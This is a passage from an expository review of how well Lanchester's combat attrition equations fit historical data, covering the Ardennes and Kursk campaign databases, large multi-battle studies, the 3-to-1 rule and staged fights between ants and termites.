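Data Memory Systems compiled the Ardennes database, which covers 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945, and delivered it with about ten cubic feet of photocopied records. The Dupuy Institute worked on the Kursk database, which dates from 1996, draws on German and Russian archives and covers 4 to 18 July 1943. In *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, Dinges (2001) reports that the Kursk database lists, for each day, the units' positions, whether they were attacking or defending, their men, weapons, losses and ammunition, and the aircraft sorties flown.

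The basic equations need a single number for each side's strength. Most studies use the weights of Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, who counted a man as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. On 12 July 1943 the Soviets in the south had 433,813 men, 432 carriers, 977 tanks and 613 guns, so their strength was

433,813 + 5 × 432 + 20 × 977 + 40 × 613 = 480,033

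Their losses that day, weighted in the same way, came to 28,492.

MacKay warned against sums like this one, which treats one tank as 20 separate targets. It does little harm here because men make up 90% of the total and tanks only 4%, even though many writers call Kursk the greatest tank battle in history.

A damaged tank counts as a loss, even if mechanics soon repair it. At Kursk, the Germans in the south had 986 tanks on 5 July and 490 on 9 July. By 11 July they had 563, although they were still losing tanks every day. The basic equations have no term for repaired tanks returning to service.

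### One campaign, several laws

Bracken used only ten days of the Ardennes campaign. The Germans attacked on the first five and the Allies on the last five. He tried many combinations of coefficients and exponents and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between calculated and actual daily losses. In two of his four models he added a tactical factor, which multiplies the defender's losses and divides the attacker's. Its best-fitting value was 1.25, so attacking was an advantage.

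| Forces counted | Tactical factor | p | q | Numbers exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat troops | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All troops | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Combat troops | none | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All troops | none | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Only the first of the four results matches the linear law exactly, though Bracken took all four as support for it. The first and third rows cover the same troops on the same days, but the third leaves out the tactical factor, which raises the numbers exponent from 1.0 to 1.6. Without that factor, the formula can explain a change in losses only by a change in numbers, even when the cause is that the other side has begun to attack.

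The search was also too narrow. When Dinges applied Bracken's method to Kursk, he tried coefficients between 4 and 12 billionths, a set he describes as more comprehensive than Bracken's. Coefficients this small suit the linear law, which multiplies the two armies' strengths, both in the hundreds of thousands. Under the square law, an army of 300,000 with a coefficient of 12 billionths would inflict 0.004 casualties a day. To produce realistic losses with such small coefficients, p and q must add up to about 2, as they do in every row of the table. In the square and logarithmic laws they add up to 1, so Bracken could hardly have picked either, however well it fitted the data.

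Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, avoided this limit by taking logarithms, which turn the formula into a straight line:

log(losses) = log(coefficient) + p × log(enemy's strength) + q × log(own strength)

Ordinary regression can then estimate the coefficients and exponents together. Fricker used data from the whole campaign, included air sorties and counted all reinforcements as present from the start. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In his preferred form, p was zero, as in the logarithmic law (numbers exponent 0).

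Later studies concentrated on when the two sides switched between attacking and defending. Chen and Chu (2001), in *Applying Lanchester's linear law to model the Ardennes campaign*, kept the linear law but estimated the day of the switch as an additional parameter. Tang (2006), in *Extending the Lanchester's Square Law to Better Fit the Attrition*, also estimated that day, but used the square law with Bracken's tactical factor. Tang's squared errors were 39% smaller than Bracken's and 20% smaller than Chen and Chu's, which implies that Chen and Chu's were about 25% smaller than Bracken's.

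When the day of the change was left free, the square law (numbers exponent 2) did better than the linear law (1), the reverse of Bracken's conclusion. But Tang chose the square law in advance instead of estimating the exponents. He regarded the Ardennes as a battle of direct fire, in which both sides aimed at enemies hiding in bunkers and ditches. That is a weak reason, because firing at hidden enemies is closer to area fire, which the linear law describes.

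### Counting only the units that fought

The Ardennes studies counted combat units whether or not they were fighting that day. Dinges, an army captain writing a master's thesis, counted the units in the Kursk database in three ways: all combat units, those in contact with the enemy, and those actually fighting.

The choice of which troops to count can reverse the force ratio. On 5 July, when the main German assault at Kursk began, the Soviets had about 508,000 men in the south against 301,000 Germans, an advantage of 1.7 to 1. But only 85,000 of the Soviets were in units that fought that day, compared with 248,000 of the Germans, so in those units the Germans outnumbered the Soviets 2.9 to 1.

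Dinges left out 4 July, when there was little fighting, and fitted the remaining 14 days with several methods. His R² compares each fit's errors with the errors from predicting each side's average daily losses every day. It is 0 if the fit does only as well as that average and negative if it does worse. This is a much harder test than the one Stymfal applied to the running totals at Iwo Jima. The table gives results with Bracken's weights.

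| Method | Units counted | p | q | Numbers exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracken's search | All | 0.1 | 2.0 | -0.9 | 0.09 |
| Bracken's search | Fighting | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Regression on logarithms | All | 5.75 | 3.34 | 3.4 | 0.11 |
| Regression on logarithms | Fighting | 0.57 | 1.69 | -0.1 | 0.55 |
| Search with free coefficients | All | 5.70 | 1.25 | 5.5 | 0.24 |
| Search with free coefficients | Fighting | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.0 | 0.58 |
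| Square law | Fighting | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Linear law | Fighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Logarithmic law | Fighting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 |

Every method fit the fighting units better than it fit all units. The fit was worst for the middle group, units in contact, where R² was at most 0.06.

The very large exponents for all units have little to do with combat. Over the 14 days, total German strength varied by less than 5%, while German daily losses varied almost tenfold. Raising German strength to a modest power cannot produce swings that large. Soviet strength fell by 22% over the same period, and German losses also tended to fall. An exponent of 5.7 turns that 22% fall into a fall of about 75%, which is why such a large exponent gives the best fit. Almost any other quantity that declined steadily through July would also have fitted the losses.

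Dinges concluded that the linear law fitted the fighting units best. Its R² rose to 0.62, the highest in his thesis, when he gave every man, carrier, tank and gun a weight of 1. The basic laws rarely fit a real battle this well, but the result is weaker evidence about the numbers exponent than it seems.

### Why the studies disagree

For the fighting units, the three methods that estimate p and q give sums of 2.2, 2.3 and 1.8, all close to the linear law's 2. The difference between p and q, which determines the numbers exponent, is much less stable, partly because the two armies' fighting strengths tended to rise and fall together. On a busy day both sides had many men in action and both lost heavily, so it is hard to tell whether a side's losses were due to the enemy's numbers or its own. The linear law's advantage over the other two laws may only mean that losses rose faster than the number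 of men fighting.

A fairer comparison is between the square and logarithmic laws, because p and q add up to 1 in both. The R² is 0.22 for the square law and 0.52 for the logarithmic law. This is evidence against a numbers exponent of 2 at Kursk, although it does not settle whether the exponent is closer to 0 or 1. The search with free coefficients put the exponent at 0, but its R² was only 0.03 higher than the linear law's.

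Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, examined how the fit changed across many combinations of exponents. A wide variety of models fitted about equally well. No version with constant coefficients, including the three basic laws, fitted very well, and none of the three laws did consistently better than the others. Lucas and Turkes say that earlier studies of the Ardennes reached such different results because, when so many combinations fit almost equally well, a small change in method can greatly change the best-fitting exponents.

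One such change is the choice of which error to minimise. Regression on logarithms minimises proportional errors, so a quiet day counts as much as a bloody one. An ordinary sum of squares gives most weight to the bloodiest days, above all 12 July, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka. The fighting Soviet units lost 18,072 men that day, about twice as many as on any other. For all units at Kursk, this choice alone changes the numbers exponent from 3.4 to 5.5. Dinges illustrates the difference with 1, 10 and 100. Their average is 37, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 10.

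Weights matter less, at least for the fighting units. When Dinges kept the exponents and coefficients of his best linear model but went back to Bracken's weights, R² fell only from 0.62 to 0.55. For all units, he also had a computer search for the best weights. The result was 1 for a tank and 615 for a gun, which raised R² to 0.32 but makes no sense as a description of Kursk. The search probably produced these weights because the Germans had far more guns than the Soviets but fewer men and tanks.

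Another approach is to fit each kind of weapon separately, without weights. Dinges thought this impractical because it would require estimating four unknowns for every type of weapon from 14 days of data. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019, revised 2024) tries it for tanks. One version attributes a side's tank losses to enemy tanks alone, and the other to enemy tanks and artillery. The second version avoids having to decide how many men a gun is worth, but it has more unknowns to estimate from the same short battle.

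### Soldiers and bullets

Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, looked for a test that did not require separating the effects of the two armies' numbers. Dividing one side's daily losses by the other's, with α for the numbers exponent, gives

Red's losses / Green's losses = (g/r) × (R/G)^(1-α)

Under the square law, this exchange ratio should fall as the day's force ratio, R/G, rises. Under the linear law it should stay constant, and under the logarithmic law it should rise in proportion to R/G. At Kursk it rose with R/G, with a correlation of 0.70. Fitting the formula to Dinges's figures for men in the fighting units gives a value of about 1.0 for 1 - α, so the numbers exponent is again about 0.

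Taken literally, this means that bringing up more men did not help either side kill more of the enemy. One other possible explanation, suggested by L. R. Speight, is that commanders send more men where they expect heavier losses. Strength and losses would then rise together because of the commanders' plans, not because of how the fighting works. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it could produce the whole pattern.

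The counting method may also contribute by linking a side's losses to its own numbers, whatever law the fighting follows. Units are counted as fighting only on days when they fight, so a side's count partly measures how many of its men were exposed to fire. The classification is also imperfect. For 4 July, it shows 97,740 Germans in fighting units, with 654 casualties, but no Soviets.

Pincombe and colleagues predicted Soviet losses better by multiplying the tonnage of small-arms ammunition that the Germans used each day by the number of Soviets fighting. The result had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. This is the linear law with ammunition tonnage in place of the number of German soldiers. The equations assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots, but for most of the battle, the amount of ammunition the Germans used had no relation to the number of soldiers in their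 fighting units.

### Splitting a campaign into phases

If soldiers fire more on some days than on others, their effectiveness is not constant. One remedy is to divide the campaign into phases and estimate new coefficients for each. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) does this for the fighting units at Kursk, using four phases: the German attack on prepared defences, the attack on hastily built ones, the German defence against the Soviet counterattack, and the German withdrawal.

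Over the whole battle, the linear law had an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. With separate phases, all three reached about 0.8, according to Pincombe and colleagues. So did a model that ignored both sides' numbers and simply predicted the average losses for each phase. Once one knows what kind of fighting was going on, the size of the armies adds almost nothing to the prediction. (The test is not very demanding, since two coefficients for each of four phases make eight, and there are only 28 daily figures to fit.)

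Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, had already met the same problem when studying a Korean War campaign. In September 1950, US-led forces landed at Inchon, on the west coast of Korea, and then recaptured Seoul. Hartley and Helmbold counted only men and modelled only the American casualties. They tested the square law with linear regression and with two criteria that penalise a model for each extra coefficient.

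Modeling the campaign as a single square-law battle with constant coefficients did not fit the data, but modeling it as three successive battles, with new coefficients every six or seven days, did. A model in which the Americans lost a constant number of men per day within each phase fitted just as well. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the campaign neither proved nor disproved the square law, and that testing it would take data from more battles.

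### "Found wanting"

Christopher Lawrence, who managed both database projects and now directs the Dupuy Institute, is more critical of the equations. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed…* (2016), he lists nine tests since 1977 that compared them with historical data, and says that none established the square law or, really, the linear law. He adds that the US military put versions of the equations into its models of ground combat in the late 1960s and early 1970s without testing them rigorously. He concludes that the equations "have been found wanting" for land warfare.

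Lawrence calls the nine tests separate and independent. Most of the analysts were independent, but seven of the tests used only the Ardennes or Kursk data, so the nine provide less evidence than fully independent tests would. Lawrence adds that Lanchester did not think the laws applied to ground combat, which is hard to reconcile with Lanchester's example of armies of 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000 men. The record still supports Lawrence's main point. For campaigns of this size, there is no good evidence of a numbers exponent of 2, and the one apparent exception, Tang's fit, assumed that value.

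Fain (1977) offers the best defence of the laws in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*. She suggests that they may describe large battles poorly because the forces are not constantly in combat, but may still predict losses while units are fighting. She cites an earlier analyst, Willard, who argued that a large battle consists of many smaller fights, some following the square law and others the linear law. A campaign total combines these fights with days of waiting, marching and repair. Fain also mentions a study that simulated Korean War battles, required units to follow the tactics of the real ones, and predicted casualties to within 1 to 13%.

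Dinges's results give this defence some support, since R² rose from about 0.1 to about 0.6 when he counted only the units that fought. They do not show that individual fights followed any particular law, because even his figures combine a whole day's fighting along a whole front. The defence also implies that the equations are much less useful to military planners than they had hoped, because predicting a campaign would require knowing in advance which units will fight each day and whether they will be attacking, dug in or retreating. At Kursk, adding the sizes of the forces to that information barely improved predictions of losses.

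## Hundreds of battles compared

The force ratio varies much more between battles than within a single campaign, where it changes too little to reveal much about the numbers exponent. Comparing battles requires only each side's starting numbers and total losses. Historians have more or less reliable figures for these in well over a thousand battles.

With p and q for the powers of the enemy's numbers and of a side's own, taking logarithms turns the exchange-ratio formula used for Kursk into a straight line:

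log(Green's losses / Red's losses) = log(r/g) + (p - q) × log(R/G)

Each battle can be plotted as a point, with the logarithm of the force ratio on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the exchange ratio on the vertical axis. The slope of the line through the points is p - q, and the numbers exponent is this slope plus 1. The slope is 1 under the square law, 0 under the linear law and -1 under the logarithmic law. A negative slope means the larger side tends to lose more men than the smaller one. The larger side may still lose a smaller fraction of its force, so numbers remain an advantage until the slope falls to -1.

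### Slopes below zero

Willard (1962), in *Lanchester as a Force in History*, applied this test to almost 1,500 land battles from 1618 to 1905. He expected a slope between 0 and 1, the range for a mixture of square-law and linear-law fights, but every slope he found was negative, whether he grouped the battles by force ratio, by casualties or by period. He concluded that his results did not justify using Lanchester's equations for large battles.

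Fain repeated the calculation for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. Most lasted two or three days, and she hoped that such short fights would suit the equations better. The slope was again negative. The correlation was only -0.26, which means that the force ratio accounted for about 7% of the variation in the exchange ratio, and she remarks that a line sloping the other way would not have fitted much worse. (The reprint of her paper gives the square law a slope of 0 and the linear law a slope of 1, the reverse of what its own equation implies. With the labels corrected, her result lies beyond the linear law, not beyond the square law.)

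Hartley analysed 857 records of battles from antiquity to 1973. Some records are individual days of the Battle of Britain, and others are rival accounts of the same Civil War battles, so there are fewer than 857 separate battles. He estimated p, the exponent on the enemy's numbers, at about 0.40 and q, the exponent on a side's own numbers, at about 0.75. Doubling the enemy's numbers would then raise a side's losses by 32%, and doubling its own would raise them by 68%. He called this the linear-logarithmic law because it falls between the linear and logarithmic laws.

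| Battles | Slope, p - q | Numbers exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Willard's, 1618 to 1905 | -0.27 to -0.87 | 0.73 to 0.13 |
| Fain's, Italy | -0.59 | 0.41 |
| Hartley's, antiquity to 1973 | -0.35 | 0.65 |

These results are less independent than they look, since Hartley's records include battles from the same Italian campaigns. They also describe a very loose pattern. Hartley's main plot does not show the exchange ratio itself but a quantity devised by Robert Helmbold,

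(R₀² - R²) / (G₀² - G²)

where R₀ and G₀ are the numbers at the start and R and G those at the end. Under the square law this ratio equals g/r. Plotted against the force ratio on logarithmic scales, it has a slope of 0 under the square law, 1 under the linear law and 2 under the logarithmic law, so the numbers exponent is 2 minus the slope. For all 857 records the slope was 1.38, with an R² of 0.41. Hartley settled on 1.35, a value that fitted all of his data sets once he had dropped two doubtful battles from one of them.

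The R² of 0.41 overstates how well the force ratio predicts losses, because the force ratio is on both axes. When losses are small, Helmbold's ratio is roughly Red's losses divided by Green's, multiplied by the force ratio, so the points would trend upward even if the force ratio had no effect on losses. Hartley and Kruse (1989), in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, simulated battles under the linear law, in which the force ratio has no such effect, and still obtained an average R² of 0.88. Without the shared force ratio, Hartley's R² falls from 0.41 to about 0.05. Helmbold and Khan (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, give summary figures for 583 battles from a database that Hartley also used, and these imply an R² of only about 0.01.

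The pattern is so loose that a few battles can change the slope a lot. Hartley's estimate of the numbers exponent for battles before 1757 is 0.03, but it rises to 1.31 when nine outlying battles are left out. His estimates for later periods, with all battles included, lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and show no steady trend. He also found no significant trend with the size of the battle, although he had too few very small fights to tell whether companies and platoons follow the square law.

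### Did longer range make numbers count for more?

Lanchester thought that long-range weapons had moved warfare from the linear law towards the square law. *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Rubio-Campillo, 2016) looked for this change in more than a thousand battles between 1620 and 1905, divided into four periods.

Rubio-Campillo compared the square, linear and logarithmic laws with a fourth model, in which both armies follow the logarithmic law but become less effective as they tire. For each trial run he picked an average and a spread for the relative effectiveness of the two sides, then drew a value at random for every battle. The computer simulated each battle from its historical starting numbers until one side had suffered its recorded losses, then measured how far the simulated casualties were from the real ones. He ran each model a million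 times for each period, kept the runs closest to the record and counted how many came from each model. This method does not require a formula for the probability of each outcome, and it approximates Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each model based on the data.

In every period, almost all of the 500 best runs used the fatigue model. The logarithmic law appeared among them only for the seventeenth century, and the square law did not appear even among the best 50,000. Charles Allen, who compiled the list of battles from a 1908 catalogue, had favoured the logarithmic law in an earlier analysis (1990).

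This is evidence against a shift to the square law before 1905, but it is weaker evidence for fatigue. In the fatigue model both sides tire at the same rate, so the effect cancels when one side's losses are divided by the other's. The model should give the same exchange ratio as the logarithmic law but take longer to reach it. Its better fit probably comes from the simulation's time steps. Tired armies lose fewer men per step, so the simulation overshoots the recorded losses by less.

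The comparison may also have favoured the logarithmic law, because Rubio-Campillo labelled the armies by which had lost the smaller fraction of its men, and under that law relative effectiveness depends only on those fractions. He found that the average advantage in effectiveness fell from 2.4 in the seventeenth century to 1.6 after 1860, and suggested that numbers came to matter more as armies became more alike. But in his preferred model the exponent for numbers is 0 in every period, so the fall shows only that the two sides' fractional losses became more similar.

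### Battles that commanders choose to fight

Fitting a single line to many battles gives a single intercept, log(r/g), which assumes that one side's relative effectiveness was the same in every battle. Helmbold called this assumption the constant fallacy and criticized Willard's and Fain's work for it. Hartley replied that he needed only the exponents to be the same in all battles, and that effectiveness could vary freely, with the intercept as its average.

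That reply works only if effectiveness is unrelated to the force ratio. If smaller forces tend to be more effective, so that g/r grows in proportion to (R/G)^k, the slope of the plot is p - q - k, and nothing in the plot separates k from p - q.

The effect can be large. Suppose every battle follows the square law, but armies fight only when both have an even chance. An even fight requires rR² = gG², so g/r = (R/G)² and k is 2. The slope is then 1 - 2 = -1, the same as under the logarithmic law. For example, 2,000 Reds are an even match for 1,000 Greens who are four times as effective, and the Reds lose two men for every Green. An analyst who saw only such battles would conclude that numbers gave no advantage, although a few hundred more men would have decided each one.

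Real selection is less strict, but it can still matter. To turn the square law into Hartley's slope of -0.35, k has to be 1.35, which means that a force outnumbered 2 to 1 would have to be, on average, about 2.5 times as effective as its enemy. Under the linear law, it would only have to be 1.3 times as effective. We would expect some selection of this kind because a small army that is neither better than its enemy nor well placed will usually retreat if it can, leaving no battle to record. Attackers also gather more men before they assault a strong position.

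Helmbold himself interpreted his data this way, keeping the square law and letting effectiveness depend on the force ratio. Hartley and Kruse accept that this fits as well as their own law when only starting and final numbers are known, but consider it unlikely. If one army spent a year training, they argue, its enemy would not become more effective in proportion. This is true, but selection can link effectiveness to the force ratio simply because commanders avoid hopeless battles, even if numbers do not affect effectiveness. Hartley and Kruse could not have found this problem in the simulations they used to test their method, because those simulations set effectiveness independently of numbers.

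Hartley took selection more seriously in a later report, where he proposed that doctrine and human nature keep some possible battles from happening. He compared the scatter of real battles with what this theory and his own law each implied, and found that his law fitted better. This comparison is evidence only against the forms of selection he modelled. He also concedes that the square or linear law, combined with some selection of this kind, could produce the slope he observed.

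His own tables contain a case where effectiveness and numbers were correlated. On the Suez front in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the battles in which Egypt attacked give a numbers exponent of 1.89, and those in which Israel attacked give 1.25. Combining the two groups gives 0.12. The groups are small and the second estimate is very uncertain, but the drop is what one would expect if the Egyptians had more men and the Israelis fought more effectively.

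Fain's data suggest the same. When she replaced the force ratio with a ratio of "combat power", which adjusts for weapons, terrain, posture, weather and sometimes morale and leadership, the slope changed from -0.59 to +0.47. If combat power were simply a better count of numbers, that slope would give an exponent of about 1.5. But the correlation was still only 0.30, and some adjustments rest on the judgement of analysts who presumably knew how the battles had ended. Which law applied also seemed to depend on position. In attacks on fortified positions, losses resembled those in an ambush, where only one side can see the other.

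Large armies also leave many of their men out of the fight. If 40,000 men meet 20,000 on a front with room for only 20,000 a side, the two sides fight with equal numbers and suffer equal losses, so the slope is 0 even if everyone at the front uses aimed fire. The battle records therefore measure the value of having more men on the field, which may be much lower than the value of having more men in action. Crowding alone would not make the slope negative, but it would reduce the amount of selection needed to do so.

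### Does the larger army win?

Commanders usually care more about winning than about the exchange ratio. Helmbold and Khan sorted 598 battles between 1600 and 1973 by force ratio and counted how many the attacker won.

| Attackers per defender | Battles | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | 5 | 60% |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 45 | 47% |
| 2/3 to 3/2 | 246 | 58% |
| 3/2 to 3 | 196 | 63% |
| More than 3 | 106 | 74% |
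| All | 598 | 62% |

Attackers with more than three times the defender's numbers won only 12 percentage points more often than attackers in general. Helmbold and Khan call force ratio an unsatisfactory predictor of victory. But the table is likely to understate how much extra troops would help in any particular battle, because defenders who stand and fight against odds of 3 to 1 probably have better positions than those who withdraw.

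Helmbold and Khan found a much closer link between victory and a parameter that Helmbold called the defender's advantage. With Red attacking and Green defending, it is

V = ½ ln(gG₀² / rR₀²)

or half the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' fighting strengths under the square law. It is positive when the defender is stronger. Nobody knows g and r in advance, so Helmbold estimated their ratio from the losses. The starting numbers then cancel, which leaves

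V = ½ ln[(1 - a²) / (1 - d²)]

where a and d are the fractions of the attackers and defenders who survive. If 90% of the attackers and 80% of the defenders survive, for instance, V is ½ ln(0.19/0.36) = -0.32, and the attacker has the advantage.

Hartley confirmed the link with his larger collection, using a parameter equal to 2V. Attackers won 47% of the battles in which the two sides lost about the same fraction of their men. They won 90% when their own fractional loss was a little over a third of the defender's, and 18% when the ratio was reversed.

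V can only be calculated after the battle, so it cannot be used to forecast the winner. It may also measure the effects of victory as much as its causes, since an army that breaks and runs loses more men. The link between V and victory was weaker for some battles of the Second World War and later. Helmbold and Khan's leading explanation was faulty data, but they had not shown that this was the cause.

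### The 3-to-1 rule

Military planners have long used a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers to win. Helmbold and Khan quote a general who defended it partly on the grounds that defenders in US Army war games usually began to lose at about that ratio. War games are poor evidence for the rule, since their results depend on the attrition formulas built into them. In the battle records, attackers won most of their battles, though they had a 3-to-1 advantage in only about a sixth of them.

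US scholars publicly disputed the rule in the 1980s, when they were arguing over whether NATO could stop a Soviet attack in Europe. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on it, and the military analyst Joshua Epstein criticised him for that, citing historical research by Trevor Dupuy. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, and Dupuy replied in 1989.

Part of the trouble is that the rule has several meanings. Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, found three versions that concern losses:

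- In a US Army manual of 1958, losses are in inverse proportion to combat power, so an attacker with a 3-to-1 advantage loses a third as many men as the defender.
- In a 1967 manual, which covers only armour, the two sides' losses are equal at 3 to 1.
- In a 1992 report from RAND, a US research organisation, the two sides lose equal fractions at 3 to 1 against prepared defences, so the attacker loses three times as many.

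The first and last differ by a factor of nine. All three can still be true under the square law if the defender is as effective as the attacker in the first case, three times as effective in the second and nine times as effective in the third. None of them can be a general rule that ignores effectiveness.

Lawrence compared the three versions with 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. None of the versions matched the data. The relationship between force ratio and exchange ratio looked much the same in both periods, which he counts against Lanchester's claim about modern weapons. He thought only a hyperbola might fit. The square law would produce a hyperbola on his axes if effectiveness were constant, but this is weak support for the law because he plotted the ratios without taking logarithms. Plotted that way, two unrelated ratios would also cluster near the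 origin, with some points spread along both axes.

In *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, Liang and Zhong (2025) study the rule theoretically. They add random fluctuations to the square law, treat the two armies' strengths like the positions of two randomly moving particles, and calculate the attacker's chance of winning when it starts with 60 against 20. If both sides can bear the same fractional loss, they break even when the defender is nine times as effective as the attacker, as in the ordinary square law. The attacker has the advantage below that point, and the defender has it above.

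The break-even point also depends on how soon each side gives up. If attackers quit after losing 30% of their force and defenders after losing 50%, the ordinary square law puts it at

9 × (1 - 0.7²) / (1 - 0.5²) = 6.12

because the defender can now afford to lose more. In Liang and Zhong's calculations, chance moves it lower still: the defender keeps an advantage even when its relative effectiveness is somewhat below 6.12. This gives the planner a second quantity to estimate besides effectiveness, and a reason why 3 to 1 might suffice against one defender and fail against another.

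The exact probabilities deserve less confidence. In the model, the attacker's chance of winning moves towards 50% as the battle goes on and does not depend on the size of the armies, so luck matters as much with 60,000 men as with 60. If each casualty were a separate chance event, luck would largely average out in big armies. It doesn't in the model because the derivation of the random term multiplies the variance of a single soldier's fate by the number of soldiers but does not multiply the average loss. Liang and Zhong also do not test any of their results against real battles.

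## Ants, chimpanzees and other animals that fight in groups

Historians cannot rerun a battle with more men on one side. Biologists can do this with ants, and it removes the main weakness of the battle records, which is that smaller armies may fight mainly when they are better than their enemies. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, suggest taking workers of a single size from each of two colonies, so that effectiveness stays the same from one fight to the next, and staging fights at many different force ratios. After each fight the experimenter counts the survivors and calculates

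(R₀^α - R^α) / (G₀^α - G^α)

which, when α is 2, is the ratio that Helmbold used for historical battles. The best estimate of the numbers exponent is the α that keeps the result most nearly constant across all the force ratios.

### Many cheap fighters or a few strong ones

The biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge brought the laws into the study of animals in 1993. Suppose a colony has enough food to raise either 400 small workers or 100 large ones, each four times as effective as a small one. The two armies are equally strong under the linear law, but under the square law the small workers have a strength of 400² = 160,000 and the large ones 4 × 100² = 40,000. Species that can gang up on their enemies should therefore favour many small fighters. Numbers bring no extra advantage in duels, so species that fight that way should favour a few strong fighters if strength rises faster than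 the food needed to raise them.

Franks and Partridge thought that ants had evolved both strategies. Army ants overwhelm other insects' nests with huge numbers of small workers, up to 200,000 in some species according to The Independent. Slave-making ants raid nests where the defenders outnumber them. As the lecture notes *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* recount, many of them release chemicals that disrupt the defence and, in Franks and Partridge's view, break the battle up into duels. (Biologists usually associate the linear law with duels, a link that Cerny (2018) credits to Franks and Partridge. Lanchester described duels only in words, and his equations for the law were those of area fire.)

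Some colonies use both kinds of fighter. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* describes ants whose smallest workers fill the front line, while much scarcer workers, some of them 500 times as heavy, suffer few losses. The enemy has to kill the small workers, which take fewer resources to raise, before the large ones. The mixed force of soldiers and tanks was also hardest to beat when its cheaper units were destroyed first.

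Other researchers used the square law to explain why leaf-cutting ants send small workers to territorial battles and why invasive ants tend to be smaller than their non-invasive relatives. These explanations are plausible, but small workers may have other advantages. When Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons reviewed the field, they knew of no study that had compared the laws with casualties in animal fights.

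### Fighting at close quarters

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons also doubted that the square law would fit. A rifle does nothing to stop an incoming bullet, so in Lanchester's equations a soldier's effectiveness protects him only by reducing the number of enemies. An ant with stronger jaws is probably also harder to kill. Animals that have to touch each other to fight also meet more often when there are more of them on either side, so a group's losses should depend partly on its own numbers. With these two changes the equations become

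dR/dt = -(g / r^(λ-1)) × R^(2-α) × G

dG/dt = -(r / g^(λ-1)) × G^(2-α) × R

Here α is the numbers exponent and λ measures how far effectiveness also works as defence. If λ is 1, it gives no direct protection, as in Lanchester's laws. If λ is 2, a group's losses depend as much on its own effectiveness as on the enemy's. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

r^λ R^α - g^λ G^α = constant

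so a side outnumbered n to 1 needs more than n^(α/λ) times the enemy's effectiveness. With α and λ both equal to 2, it needs only n times, the same as under the ordinary linear law, even though its enemies can gang up.

The third change concerns crowding. Two ants may kill an opponent faster than one can, but a tenth attacker adds little because there is hardly any room left around the victim. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons therefore let the death rate of each animal depend on the odds against its side, x, through the factor

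x / (A + x)

which rises quickly at first and then levels off. If A is 3, the factor is 0.5 for a side outnumbered 3 to 1 and 0.1 for its enemies, who face odds of 1/3. The smaller side then needs five times the effectiveness to hold its own, where the square law would require nine.

| Model | Effectiveness needed when outnumbered 3 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Square law | more than 9 times |
| Crowding, A = 3 | more than 5 times |
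| Linear law | more than 3 times |
| Square law, effectiveness also defends (λ = 2) | more than 3 times |
| Crowding, A = 3, effectiveness also defends | more than 2.2 times |
| Linear law, effectiveness also defends | more than 1.7 times |

All three changes make numbers matter less relative to quality, but how much less depends on the values of α, λ and A, which can be found only by experiment.

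### Staged battles between insects

In *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law*, Plowes and Adams (2005) reported the first test of the law on an animal. They staged battles between groups of fire ants at different force ratios and counted the dead. The casualties did not fit the square law. Fighting strength rose roughly in proportion to the number of ants, an exponent of about 1, so adding ants did little to improve a group's ratio of kills to losses.

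Later experiments mostly agree. *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (Clifton, 2022) set termites from different colonies against each other at fixed ratios. The larger army had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. *Size distribution and battles in wood ants* (Batchelor, Santini and Briffa, 2012) concluded that a group's fighting ability is the sum of its members' abilities, as under the linear law.

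In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014) looked more closely at how ants gang up. In each of 20 trials, they put ten workers from each of two species in a dish 10 cm across and filmed them for an hour. *Lasius paralienus*, the slightly larger species, won more of the duels. *Lasius neglectus*, an invasive species, attacked first and cooperated, with two or three workers holding a single opponent. The researchers never saw two *L. paralienus* attack the same enemy.

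Santarlasci and colleagues' model treats ants like atoms and groups of fighting ants like molecules. One ant of each species can form a pair, at a rate proportional to the number of free ants on each side. The pair can separate, one of the two ants can die, or a second *L. neglectus* can join, and then a third. Each of these events is a "reaction" with its own rate. They estimated the rates of all 15 reactions from the films. If ants met only in pairs and their fights were very short, losses would depend on the product of the two sides' numbers, as in the linear law. Groups of three and four make the numbers of *L. neglectus* matter more, but this effect is limited because no group had more than four ants.

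In a separate experiment, they counted the dead after five hours for seven combinations of starting numbers. Each row of the table shows the average of five battles, and the exchange ratio is *L. paralienus* deaths divided by *L. neglectus* deaths.

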